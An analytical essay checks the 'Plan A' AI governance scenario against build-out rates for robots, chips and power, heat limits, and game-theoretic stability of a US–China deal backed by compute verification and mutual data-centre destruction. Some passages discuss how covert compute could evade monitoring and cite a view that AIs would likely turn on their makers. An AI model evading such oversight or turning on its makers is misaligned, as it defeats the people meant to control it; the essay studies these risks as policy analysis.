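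In the Plan A scenario, AIs become capable of doing most white-collar jobs in the 2030s, and voters choose to pay everyone an income, called a "citizen's dividend". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the amount as $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives $45,000 in 2032. Both are second-hand accounts of the scenario, and their figures are hard to reconcile unless they adjust for price changes differently.

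The first payment looks affordable. At $25,000 for each of about 345 million Americans, it comes to $8.6 trillion, roughly a quarter of today's GDP. The 2035 dividend, at $1.6 million each, comes to about $550 trillion, or 17 times today's GDP. The review reports that American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033. Three years of 80% growth multiplies output by 5.8, so the 2032 economy would have to be about $95 trillion, three times today's, for 2035 output to equal the dividend.

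The apparent contradiction probably comes from the unit of measurement. The dividend is tied to computing power, which grows fourfold each year in the scenario. Over three years that is a 64-fold increase, exactly the ratio of $1.6 million to $25,000. If so, people in 2035 could buy 64 times as much computing as with the first dividend, but not 64 times as much food or housing. The figure would then be consistent with the growth rate, but it would be a poor measure of how well off people would feel.

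The scenario also contains a possible source of the money. Governments cap the number of robots, at 80 million in the United States in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If the US government sold every permit at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, about enough to pay everyone in the country $45,000 for one year. On paper, this would achieve economic closure, because people would spend the dividend on what the robots make, robot owners would use the revenue to buy permits, and the permit sales would fund the dividend. If the government gave the permits to existing companies, the scarcity would enrich those companies' owners instead.

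### What stays scarce

Robot permits are scarce because governments limit them, but some things would be scarce anyway. Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses on a beach. If every family's income rises 64-fold, there are still ten houses, and their price rises until ninety families give up. Trammell and Patel expect the super-rich to bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches while ignoring ordinary houses around Kansas City. An author who promises abundance for everyone has to say who gets the beach houses, and who owns the land and energy that the machines need.

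For now these owners receive about 5% of world income, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, though the two expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but nobody would want to own it if the tax were higher than the rent. At today's share, taxes on natural resources could therefore raise at most about 5% of income, less than half the cost of Nayebi's basic income.

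## Could the factories, power plants and robots be built in the time given?

Balanced accounts show that a depicted economy has a buyer for every robot. They don't show that anyone could have built the robots by the date in the story. That depends on the build-out rate, which is how fast a society can add physical capacity such as power plants, chip factories or robots. To check it, a reader lists what the scenario needs, divides each amount by what exists today and counts the doublings:

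number of doublings = log₂(amount needed / amount that exists)

Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That would take ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, or five if it doubled every six months. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. At that pace, ten doublings would take 60 years.

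Plan A caps the number of American robots at 80 million in 2032. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* that factories worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If production had grown at that pace in earlier years too, those years would add about a third, so the world had roughly 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. If the robots in Plan A are humanoids and the country reaches the cap, that number would have to double 12 times in seven years, or once every seven months.

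That is slightly slower than the current trend, but Denain and Rivière doubt that the trend will last. Small numbers are easy to double, and most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. If the cap also covers simpler machines, such as the 570,000 robotic arms made in 2025, the target is much easier to reach. An author who gives a number of robots should therefore say what counts as a robot.

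### What people have built quickly

The table compares some measured rates. Denain and Rivière collected the figures for weapons, rubber and robotic arms. The data centre records come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and *AI energy use*. The solar panel figure comes from Forethought, and the last row comes from the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

| What grew | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
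|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.5 | 6 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 | 16 months |
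| Solar panels | 1.4 | about 2 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025 | 1.17 | 4.4 years |
| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 1.09 | 8 years |

The fastest rates come from wartime, when car factories switched to making military vehicles. Production fell sharply once the demand disappeared. Even with wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. The data centre records cover only the largest site at any time, and its size can grow much faster than total data centre capacity.

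Denain and Rivière extrapolate from the historical cases to estimate that, if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, factories would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They then look for the input that would run out first. It wouldn't be labour, because the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need only about 40,000 builders and 40,000 to 120,000 operators. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

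The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 robots a year even if humanoids get the entire supply. Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise reducer output by a factor of 10 to 30. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

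If production reached 10 million a year by then and kept doubling annually, factories would make another 43 million humanoids in 2031 and 2032. Plan A allows almost twice as many in the United States alone. This doesn't refute Plan A, since Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't yet help much in building other robots. But such a scenario should explain how AI gets around the shortage of gears.

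### Chips and electricity

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, is due to have 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then have slightly more than doubled in a year and a half, which is slower than the trend of doubling every ten months. A company could still overtake the Wisconsin site, because the biggest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Smaller sites can be built much faster. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data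 centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

Readers can also check a scenario's pace of construction against data centre spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest listed data centre operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026. If all of that went into AI sites, it would pay for about 17 gigawatts. A scenario that adds 500 gigawatts in one year therefore needs about 30 times as much money, or much cheaper construction.

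Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. The IEA already lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, as well as slow grid connections and approvals.

In Plan A, computing power grows fourfold each year. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, electricity use would multiply by about 2.9 (4/1.4) every year, and by 23 over three years. If American AI used 100 gigawatts in 2032, it would use 2,300 in 2035, nearly five times what the whole country uses today. The scenario therefore requires either much faster progress in chip efficiency or an extraordinary number of new power plants.

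Money may not be what limits the construction of chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, invested $150 billion over five years. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have covered the last three years of that investment. It is harder to judge how fast TSMC's equipment suppliers could expand, especially those that make the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

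### Robots that build robots

Workers were scarce in every wartime expansion. If robots could do all the work, including making more robots, that limit would disappear. In a note for the research organisation Forethought, which labels it rough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion. They expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI and to move more slowly at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once but would need years to make millions of robots.

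Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, coaching each of them through cameras and microphones. They estimate that this doubles workers' productivity, that better-run companies add a factor of three, and that office workers moving into manual jobs add another factor of two. They round the total to a tenfold rise in physical output. In the second stage, fully automated factories can produce everything needed for more factories. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) build almost any structure that physics allows.

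Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that automated factories could double the number of robots in about a year. One estimate uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth. At that rate it could reproduce its capital in two years, and good management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and hurrying costs more. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the office staff.

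Both estimates assume that money can be converted directly into machinery. But manufacturing output includes food and medicine, which can't be used to build factories, and once a robot has earned back its price, its owner can buy a second one only if someone has built it.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doublings to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Data from other industries suggest that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. Ten doublings then take 5.4 years instead of ten, and infinitely many fit into six years. As in the forecasting model behind AI 2027, the dates depend mostly on the assumed rate of improvement.

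Since no real series of doublings can go on like this, Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Because flies have brains and respond to their surroundings, Davidson and Hadshar take them as proof that fairly sophisticated machines could reproduce in days. Flies do show that physics permits this, but they eat sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial replicator would have to start from ore and also produce chips. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that simple replicators could multiply first and build complex machines later, but the estimate should also include the time for that later work.

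### Mines, permits and missing parts

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work with today's production methods. It uses official tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. In Plan A, American output grows by a little over 80% a year, doubling every 14 months. If physical output grew that fast, Binder's figures imply that the economy would have to reinvest about 70% of it, leaving 30% for everything people consume.

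Those rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, from the series behind Binder's essay, starts from the present economy and finds that electricity is the slowest essential sector to expand. With construction time included, electricity output takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. This makes Plan A's rising demand for computing even harder to meet.

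Binder's calculation already allows for depreciation, which matters more once growth slows. If a billion robots each last five years, 200 million must be replaced every year to keep the number steady. An author who depicts a rich, stable world still has to include the factories that make the replacements.

As the best ores run out, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment, but *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that this would lower a yearly growth rate of 79% by only about two percentage points. Oil is a more serious constraint, because building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead, output would take closer to two years to double.

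Binder doubts that permits could stop the expansion, because a state that banned the robots would fall behind as its neighbours got rich. That argument is reasonable for the long run but much weaker for a scenario with a deadline, because three years of hearings would be enough to make the scenario's dates wrong.

Experiments also take time. Binder avoids this problem by assuming no new technology, but somebody must first have developed robots that can do every job. Engineers can speed up wear tests on a robot's joints, but they may still miss faults that appear only after years outdoors.

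Objections about complex supply chains are the hardest to answer with national tables, because a table can show plenty of machinery even when every chip factory is waiting for the same machine. In the comments on Part 1, one reader argued that chips could become the main bottleneck, and Binder replied that they account for a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that producers could make up for long waits by expanding more. The reader wasn't convinced that money could speed up such a complicated industry. Binder conceded that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck.

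Factories also depend partly on tacit knowledge that experienced workers have never written down. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks AI is close to being able to run mines, factories and chip plants without people, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this might never happen.

A forum member who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. That seems right, though the work is still enough to rule out some scenarios. In one ending of AI 2027, an AI spends about three months of 2030 covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no area, but a million square kilometres, about a fourteenth of Antarctica, would hold roughly 200 terawatts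 of panels. The world has about 3 terawatts, so this would take six doublings, or one every five months if they were spread over the two and a half years since superintelligence arrived in the story. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that existing methods, rearranged to suit robots, would allow doublings of four to eight months. So the ending is just about possible if the economy skips the slow first years or the AI invents much better methods.

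### The heat limit

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would catch up in

ln 6,000 / ln 1.3 ≈ 33 years.

The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the absolute temperature would have to rise by 19%, taking the average from about 15°C to about 70°C. Serious trouble would start much earlier, because after 16 years the extra heat would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight, which is more than half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 80% growth a year, the extra heat would reach 1% in only seven years.

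A scenario can avoid the limit for a while if its economy produces more from each unit of energy. Solar panels also help, because they mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than reaches them. Fusion power doesn't help, since it adds new heat.

### Moving industry into space

Industry in space could use far more of the Sun's output, which is about 20 trillion times present human energy use. But energy use growing at 30% a year would reach that total in about 117 years, only 84 years after reaching the limit on Earth.

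The AI Futures Project published a plan for governing space alongside Plan A, but the best-known engineering study is older. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that humanity could probably build Dyson spheres, which surround a star with solar collectors, and send self-copying probes to distant galaxies. They wanted to know why nobody has seen aliens, so they only needed to show that such a project was feasible. In their design, machines launch material from Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, which power further launches. A forum thread, *Intergalactic colonization and the Fermi Paradox* (tmazanec1, 2015), gives the paper's time for dismantling Mercury as 31 years, with most of the work done in the last year.

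Heat limits the speed here as well. Lifting all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so doing it within a year requires 6 × 10²² watts. If only 1% of that energy stayed behind as heat, the surface would have to reach about 3,400 kelvin to radiate it away, and rock melts at less than half that temperature. Over a century, the same loss would require about 1,100 kelvin, which most rock could withstand. The project may therefore be possible in principle, but not within a year unless almost no heat reaches the planet.

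Armstrong and Sandberg's case depends on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation". The machines would have to mine, refine, make their own replacement parts and repair one another without regular deliveries from Earth. Even reaching Mercury is slow with present methods. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to enter orbit around it. A scenario with a Dyson sphere ten years after AGI needs an explanation of how the machines get there and how they make chips.

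### Bottlenecks that move and limits that don't

Treating a current shortage as permanent would be a misuse of these checks. The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year reflects the capacity of reducer factories in the mid-2020s, and companies can build more factories. An analyst who treated prewar American production of synthetic rubber as a ceiling would have been wrong within a few years. It is more useful to ask how long each shortage would take to remove, as Denain and Rivière do for reducers.

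The opposite mistake is to treat the laws of nature as the only limits. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. That is more than 10,000 robots per person, and the calculation doesn't show why anyone would build that many. Physics would have allowed the United States to generate much more electricity than it did, but generation stayed roughly flat for decades because, as Ostrovsky notes, demand hardly grew. Permits are harder to classify than gears or heat, because a government can enforce them for decades or suspend them within a week.

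## Would governments, companies and rulers keep acting as the scenario says?

A government that can suspend its permit rules within a week can also leave a treaty. In Plan A, the deal between the United States and China lasts from 2029 to 2040, even though cheating during those years could give either country enormous power. To test a scenario like this, a reader can ask what each actor would gain at each stage by acting differently.

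A situation is an equilibrium if no actor would gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. If an actor would gain, the author has to change the story or explain why that actor doesn't change its behaviour. The reason could be ignorance, habit or conscience, but the author should say which.

### Writing the plan down

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) recommends this test as part of a broader exercise of writing a policy out as a story to see where it breaks down.

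Some proposals turn out to have little content. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI, for example, sounds good but is hard to turn into a plan for who builds what. Others rest on a poor analogy. Retraining may have helped workers displaced by earlier machines, but AGI could also learn the new jobs. Many strategies end too early, when America beats China to AGI. The essayist Gwern has asked what the winner would then do with a year's lead. A complete strategy would have to choose whether to hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the growth until China catches up.

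A policy can also miss the main problem. Suppose Congress had made AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and events then followed AI 2027. OpenBrain, the leading company in that scenario, is unsure whether it can trust its most capable model, but shutting the model down would mean losing its lead over a Chinese rival that is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision.

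The exercise also changed Plan A. Its authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but a robust agreement would be much harder without a way to check compliance, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. They also made verification research a higher priority for the real world.

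Plan A assumes that America "makes only good choices", as Astral Codex Ten explains, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. This assumption is reasonable for the initial decision, because the plan is advice to the American government. It is harder to defend for the following eleven years, because Americans elect a president in 2032 and 2036, and the winner may think the deal was a mistake.

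### How long a promise can last

A simple game shows when two states would keep an agreement that neither can enforce in court. Each year, each state either cooperates by keeping the agreement or defects by breaking it for its own gain. While both cooperate, each gets 3 points a year. If one defects while the other is still cooperating, the defector gets 10 points that year. The other state then defects too, and each gets 1 point a year from then on.

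Let δ be the value of next year's payoff relative to the same payoff this year. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 7/9. So each state must value next year's payoff at 78% or more of this year's. A leader who expects to lose office next year might not.

The threshold rises if the deal seems more likely to fail for other reasons. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports Plan A's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year if the risk is the same each year. The table shows the effect of this and some other changes to the game.

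| Change to the game | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| The deal has a 6% chance each year of collapsing anyway | 83% |
| The rival takes two years to respond instead of one | 88% |
| The defector gets 2 a year afterwards instead of 1 | 88% |
| The defector gets 3 or more a year afterwards | None is high enough |

The last row is the dangerous one for AI. The other rows assume the rival can punish a defector by making its later years worse. But suppose the defector builds superintelligence first, can no longer be stopped, and gets 10 every year. Defecting is then worth 10/(1 − δ), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating at any δ, so even a very patient player does better by defecting.

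A state that defects would not be certain of winning. If its chance of a permanent victory is p, and it otherwise gets 1 a year as before, cooperation holds when δ(1 − p) ≥ 7/9. A state that values next year at 90% of this year would defect if it thought its chance of winning was above 14%. Even a state that values next year almost as much as this year would defect above 22%. These percentages depend on the invented payoffs, but with any similar payoffs, a fairly small chance of permanent victory is enough to lead a state to defect.

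The game leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its own AI. A state that expects a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone would not see it as a prize. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. If both governments believed that, neither would want to race. A government that thought the danger was 5% might decide differently, so the deal's stability depends heavily on how dangerous each leader believes the technology to be.

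### Is there a deal both sides would sign?

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't produce an agreement by itself. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If a deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI commentator Zvi accepts that there may be no terms that suit both if China insists on equality and America on superiority. But he expects the gains from a deal to be very large at that level of AI, and he notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them.

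Large gains make a bargain easier when both sides care about how much they get, but they help less when each side cares about having more than the other. Plan A gives a partial answer, which is that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. If China catches up, its interest in a deal weakens but America's grows. At least one government is therefore likely to want to negotiate at any given time, though a treaty requires both to agree.

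*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects the cap on robots to be the hardest term to settle. The United States would object to caps based on the number of robots each country already has, a limit per person would reduce China's lead, and the negotiators would also have to agree on what a robot is. The review also compares Plan A with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the reviewer thinks was not hopelessly far from working. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, and Plan A could not wait 17 years.

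Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while their governments continued to distrust and spy on each other. It's a good example of cooperation between rivals. But Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union, whereas in Plan A governments cooperate to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. The wartime alliance also broke down within a few years of the German surrender.

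Friedman points out that a US president can't reorganize the AI industry alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear claims over property, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China can direct its industry more easily but has little experience of independent audits. He thinks Plan A treats each country as if it had the other's strengths as well as its own.

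Secret algorithms are companies' main advantage over competitors, so requiring everyone to publish their research would remove most of the reward for racing to find better algorithms. This is one of the strongest parts of Plan A, because it changes what companies want instead of only restricting what they do. But it also gives each company a new reason to defect, since a company that hid one important discovery would have the only secret in the industry.

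The authors think adoption is unlikely. Friedman reports their odds as 3% to 15%, depending on the author, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. The difference may come from the broader wording or from the date, since Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare why he had already changed his estimate. Combining the higher range with the 48% gives roughly a 3% to 10% chance that governments adopt such a plan and that it survives ten years in good condition.

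Plan A is a forecast from the deal onwards, so the 48% chance that the deal lasts until 2040 matters more for judging the story than the odds of adoption. By that estimate, which is the AI Futures Project's own, the deal lasts as long as it does in the story in only about half of the futures that begin with one. That is acceptable if readers know it, but someone who reads only the story would think the deal much more likely to last.

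### Finding the cheat

A state can punish only the cheating it detects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Verification for AI in data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would put simple monitoring devices in every data centre. Computers in another data centre, built for the purpose and checked by both sides, could then analyse the records without revealing either side's secrets.

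Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimates that the monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially, and then perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Friedman replies that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not started or is not on track, though the scenario allows only about three years for it.

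The remaining 1% also becomes more important over time. Computing power in Plan A grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. If 1% were still undeclared in 2033, the hidden part would about equal all the computing power the world had in 2030, the year superintelligence would have arrived without the deal. Monitoring the chip factories should keep the hidden share much smaller, so the plan depends on tracking new chips at least as much as on finding old ones.

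A covert project with few chips could still succeed if it found a far more efficient kind of AI. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that such jumps have been rare, and that Plan A gives no reason to expect more of them. The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks the authors' estimates of how much computing power a covert project would need are plausible but uncertain, and has become more nervous about them.

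Even perfect monitoring produces evidence that somebody has to interpret. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and both sides in the Cold War knew that the other could see them. But the first sign of a forbidden AI project might be unusual readings from a data centre, which experts interpret differently. An official whose report would start a crisis has a strong motive to accept an innocent explanation. The paper describes possible failures of this kind, in which regulators defer to companies or leaders approve weak evidence of safety because they want to go ahead. Incentives that deter deliberate cheating work badly on people who have persuaded themselves that they aren't cheating.

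### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Plan A's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from the United States in the same way. If either government breaks the deal, the other can bomb its data centres and shut down its chips by withholding the messages.

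The arrangement is so drastic because the deal makes its own collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the growing stock of computers to dry wood piling up inside a city with a fire at its gates. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. With 100 times as much computing power in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase, it would take less than a day. A defector could also use every algorithm that the deal had made public but banned.

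A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time regardless of computing power. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it on the first day. The estimate of "less than a day" is therefore probably too short. But the general point still holds. The gain from defecting grows every year while the time to respond shrinks, so a deal that is in equilibrium in 2030 may not be in 2036.

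Kokotajlo answers the danger by arguing that destroying the new data centres would return both sides roughly to where they were before the deal. Each country also keeps a reserve of stored chips in proportion to what it had at the start. But someone would still have to order the data centres destroyed.

Davidson doubts that anybody would attack a rival's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, Russia's ability to strike back keeps America from attacking Russia. By the same logic, America's ability to strike back keeps China from attacking American data centres. The threat of retaliation therefore protects both sides' data centres, including those of a state that has cheated.

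Punishment in the repeated game was believable because the injured state only had to stop cooperating, which was in its interest anyway. Under Plan A, a state that punished cheating would lose its own data centres. Robots and chip factories could quickly replace what the bombs destroyed, so both sides would have to destroy those too, and they make up most of the physical economy. The cheating state might already have copied its best AI to safety. China would also end up weaker relative to America, with about a tenth of American computing power instead of about half, because its stored reserve is so small. A Chinese leader who learned that America had cheated might well prefer to join the race.

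He would carry out the threat only if he thought a race was worse than losing most of his economy. Both governments would have to keep believing that for a decade, through changes of leader and heavy lobbying. Davidson notes that the chip company Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, when far less was at stake.

One possible fix is to have reliable AI systems, rather than people, decide to bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation. The threat would then be believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies. Friedman worries about false alarms even with people in charge, because a state that fears losing its exposed data centres may decide to strike first. A third power would add another difficulty. If Europe's data centres were divided between places that America could reach and places that China could reach,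 China and Europe could cheat together and America could not stop them.

Davidson prefers to begin by limiting the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, because governments could build more chips later but would be reluctant to destroy valuable ones. The disadvantages are that algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and smaller models might be harder to understand. He remains sympathetic to Plan A and isn't sure which approach is safer.

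Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an earlier deterrence proposal from 2025, needs no treaty. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking the data centre. Measures to keep this stable include announcing in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see into them. The threat is easier to believe than Plan A's, because sabotaging one project is cheap and doesn't automatically harm the saboteur. But the victim can retaliate, and each side has to judge when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance. With several projects running in secret, a state could easily act too late or attack a harmless project.

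Plan A is also vague about what happens before any bombing. It describes how each government can see what the other is doing, but not how they would settle a disagreement about whether a training method is too dangerous. In the story, countries bargain, and the more powerful ones have more say. Its authors say they debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and consider even a loose arrangement better than what exists now. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable to a rival would first want to know the rules for settling disputes.

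### States that no longer need their citizens

A stable deal between two governments does not ensure that either will keep serving its own people. Governments have long needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and citizens had bargaining power because they could refuse. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and nearly everyone receives the citizen's dividend. Citizens could then lose influence over their government, a process known as gradual disempowerment. This can happen without a coup or a hostile AI, because companies and ministries have their own incentives to replace workers and officials, and each replacement leaves citizens with a little less bargaining power.

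The repeated game applies here too, with cooperation meaning that rulers pay the dividend and respect elections. If citizens can respond to a broken promise by striking and withholding taxes, a ruler who breaks his promise gets a payoff of 1 a year afterwards, so he keeps it as long as he values next year at least 78% as much as this year. If machines do the work and the policing, he might get 2 a year after breaking it, and he keeps it only if he values next year at least 88% as much. If he would get 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough to make him keep it.

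A serious objection to this argument is that states already support many people who will never work again, usually without a threat of revolt. A ruler would also gain little by stopping the payments in a much larger economy. If the economy were 20 times as large as today's, giving everyone today's average income would take only 5% of output. Starvation is therefore unlikely, but elections remain at risk, because a ruler can pay people well and still want to stay in office.

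Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Saudi Arabia has used it to fund generous public services while giving citizens hardly any say in national government. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, and has kept them. So a state that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can remain democratic, at least if it starts that way. But the comparison is imperfect, because Norway still needed Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers.

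Plan A includes some protection. Because all research is public, people can see what values companies train into their AIs, which makes it harder to build a police force secretly loyal to one man. With many companies in many countries offering similar AIs, no single owner controls them all. But the deal with China doesn't penalize an American government that abandons these rules at home, or a Chinese government that never applies them. Most AI would run in data centres that governments can monitor, so either government could read its own citizens' requests without breaking any promise to the other.

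The authors reply that the alternatives are worse on this point, and that several governments sharing power, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a recommendation, but it doesn't answer doubts about the prediction that citizens would keep their influence.

### Leaders who don't follow incentives

The equilibrium test assumes that actors know what is good for them and do it. A reader of *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* thought this made the test useless for a leader like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and shifting export controls seemed to the reader to come from ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump's AI programme on television, national incentives would stay the same, but American policy might change a great deal. The AI Futures Project had conceded in a footnote that actors may fail to serve their own interests,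 and asked only that a scenario explain why. This keeps the test usable, but it also lets an author explain away almost any implausible decision by making the leader vain or confused.

Unpredictable leaders can also make a hopeful scenario more plausible. Zvi recalls that in January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to confine people to their homes and hand out trillions in cash. He adds that the White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded far-fetched a few months earlier. A government's refusal to consider a policy today is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse in a crisis.

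The example of John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of game theory, shows the danger of trusting this kind of reasoning too much. He reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, though the evidence is partly indirect and includes his wife and daughter's belief that he did. His reasoning was presumably that if war is inevitable and the enemy is getting stronger, it is better to fight now. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought that war, and the premise that it was inevitable left out much of what restrained them, including domestic politics, allies and horror at the weapons themselves. Their survival doesn't prove that the danger was small, since they came close to war more than once.

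This kind of reasoning can also bring about what it predicts. Suppose that in the repeated game, a state that cooperates alone gets nothing. If each side expects the other to defect every year, neither gains by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The payoffs are the same as before, and only the expectations differ. A race can therefore be an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible, and advisers who tell both governments that a race is unavoidable make one more likely. Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A before its release, rejects its framing of a race with China and expects other disruptions to matter more. Zvi also dislikes the framing, but thinks officials in Washington would dismiss a scenario without it.

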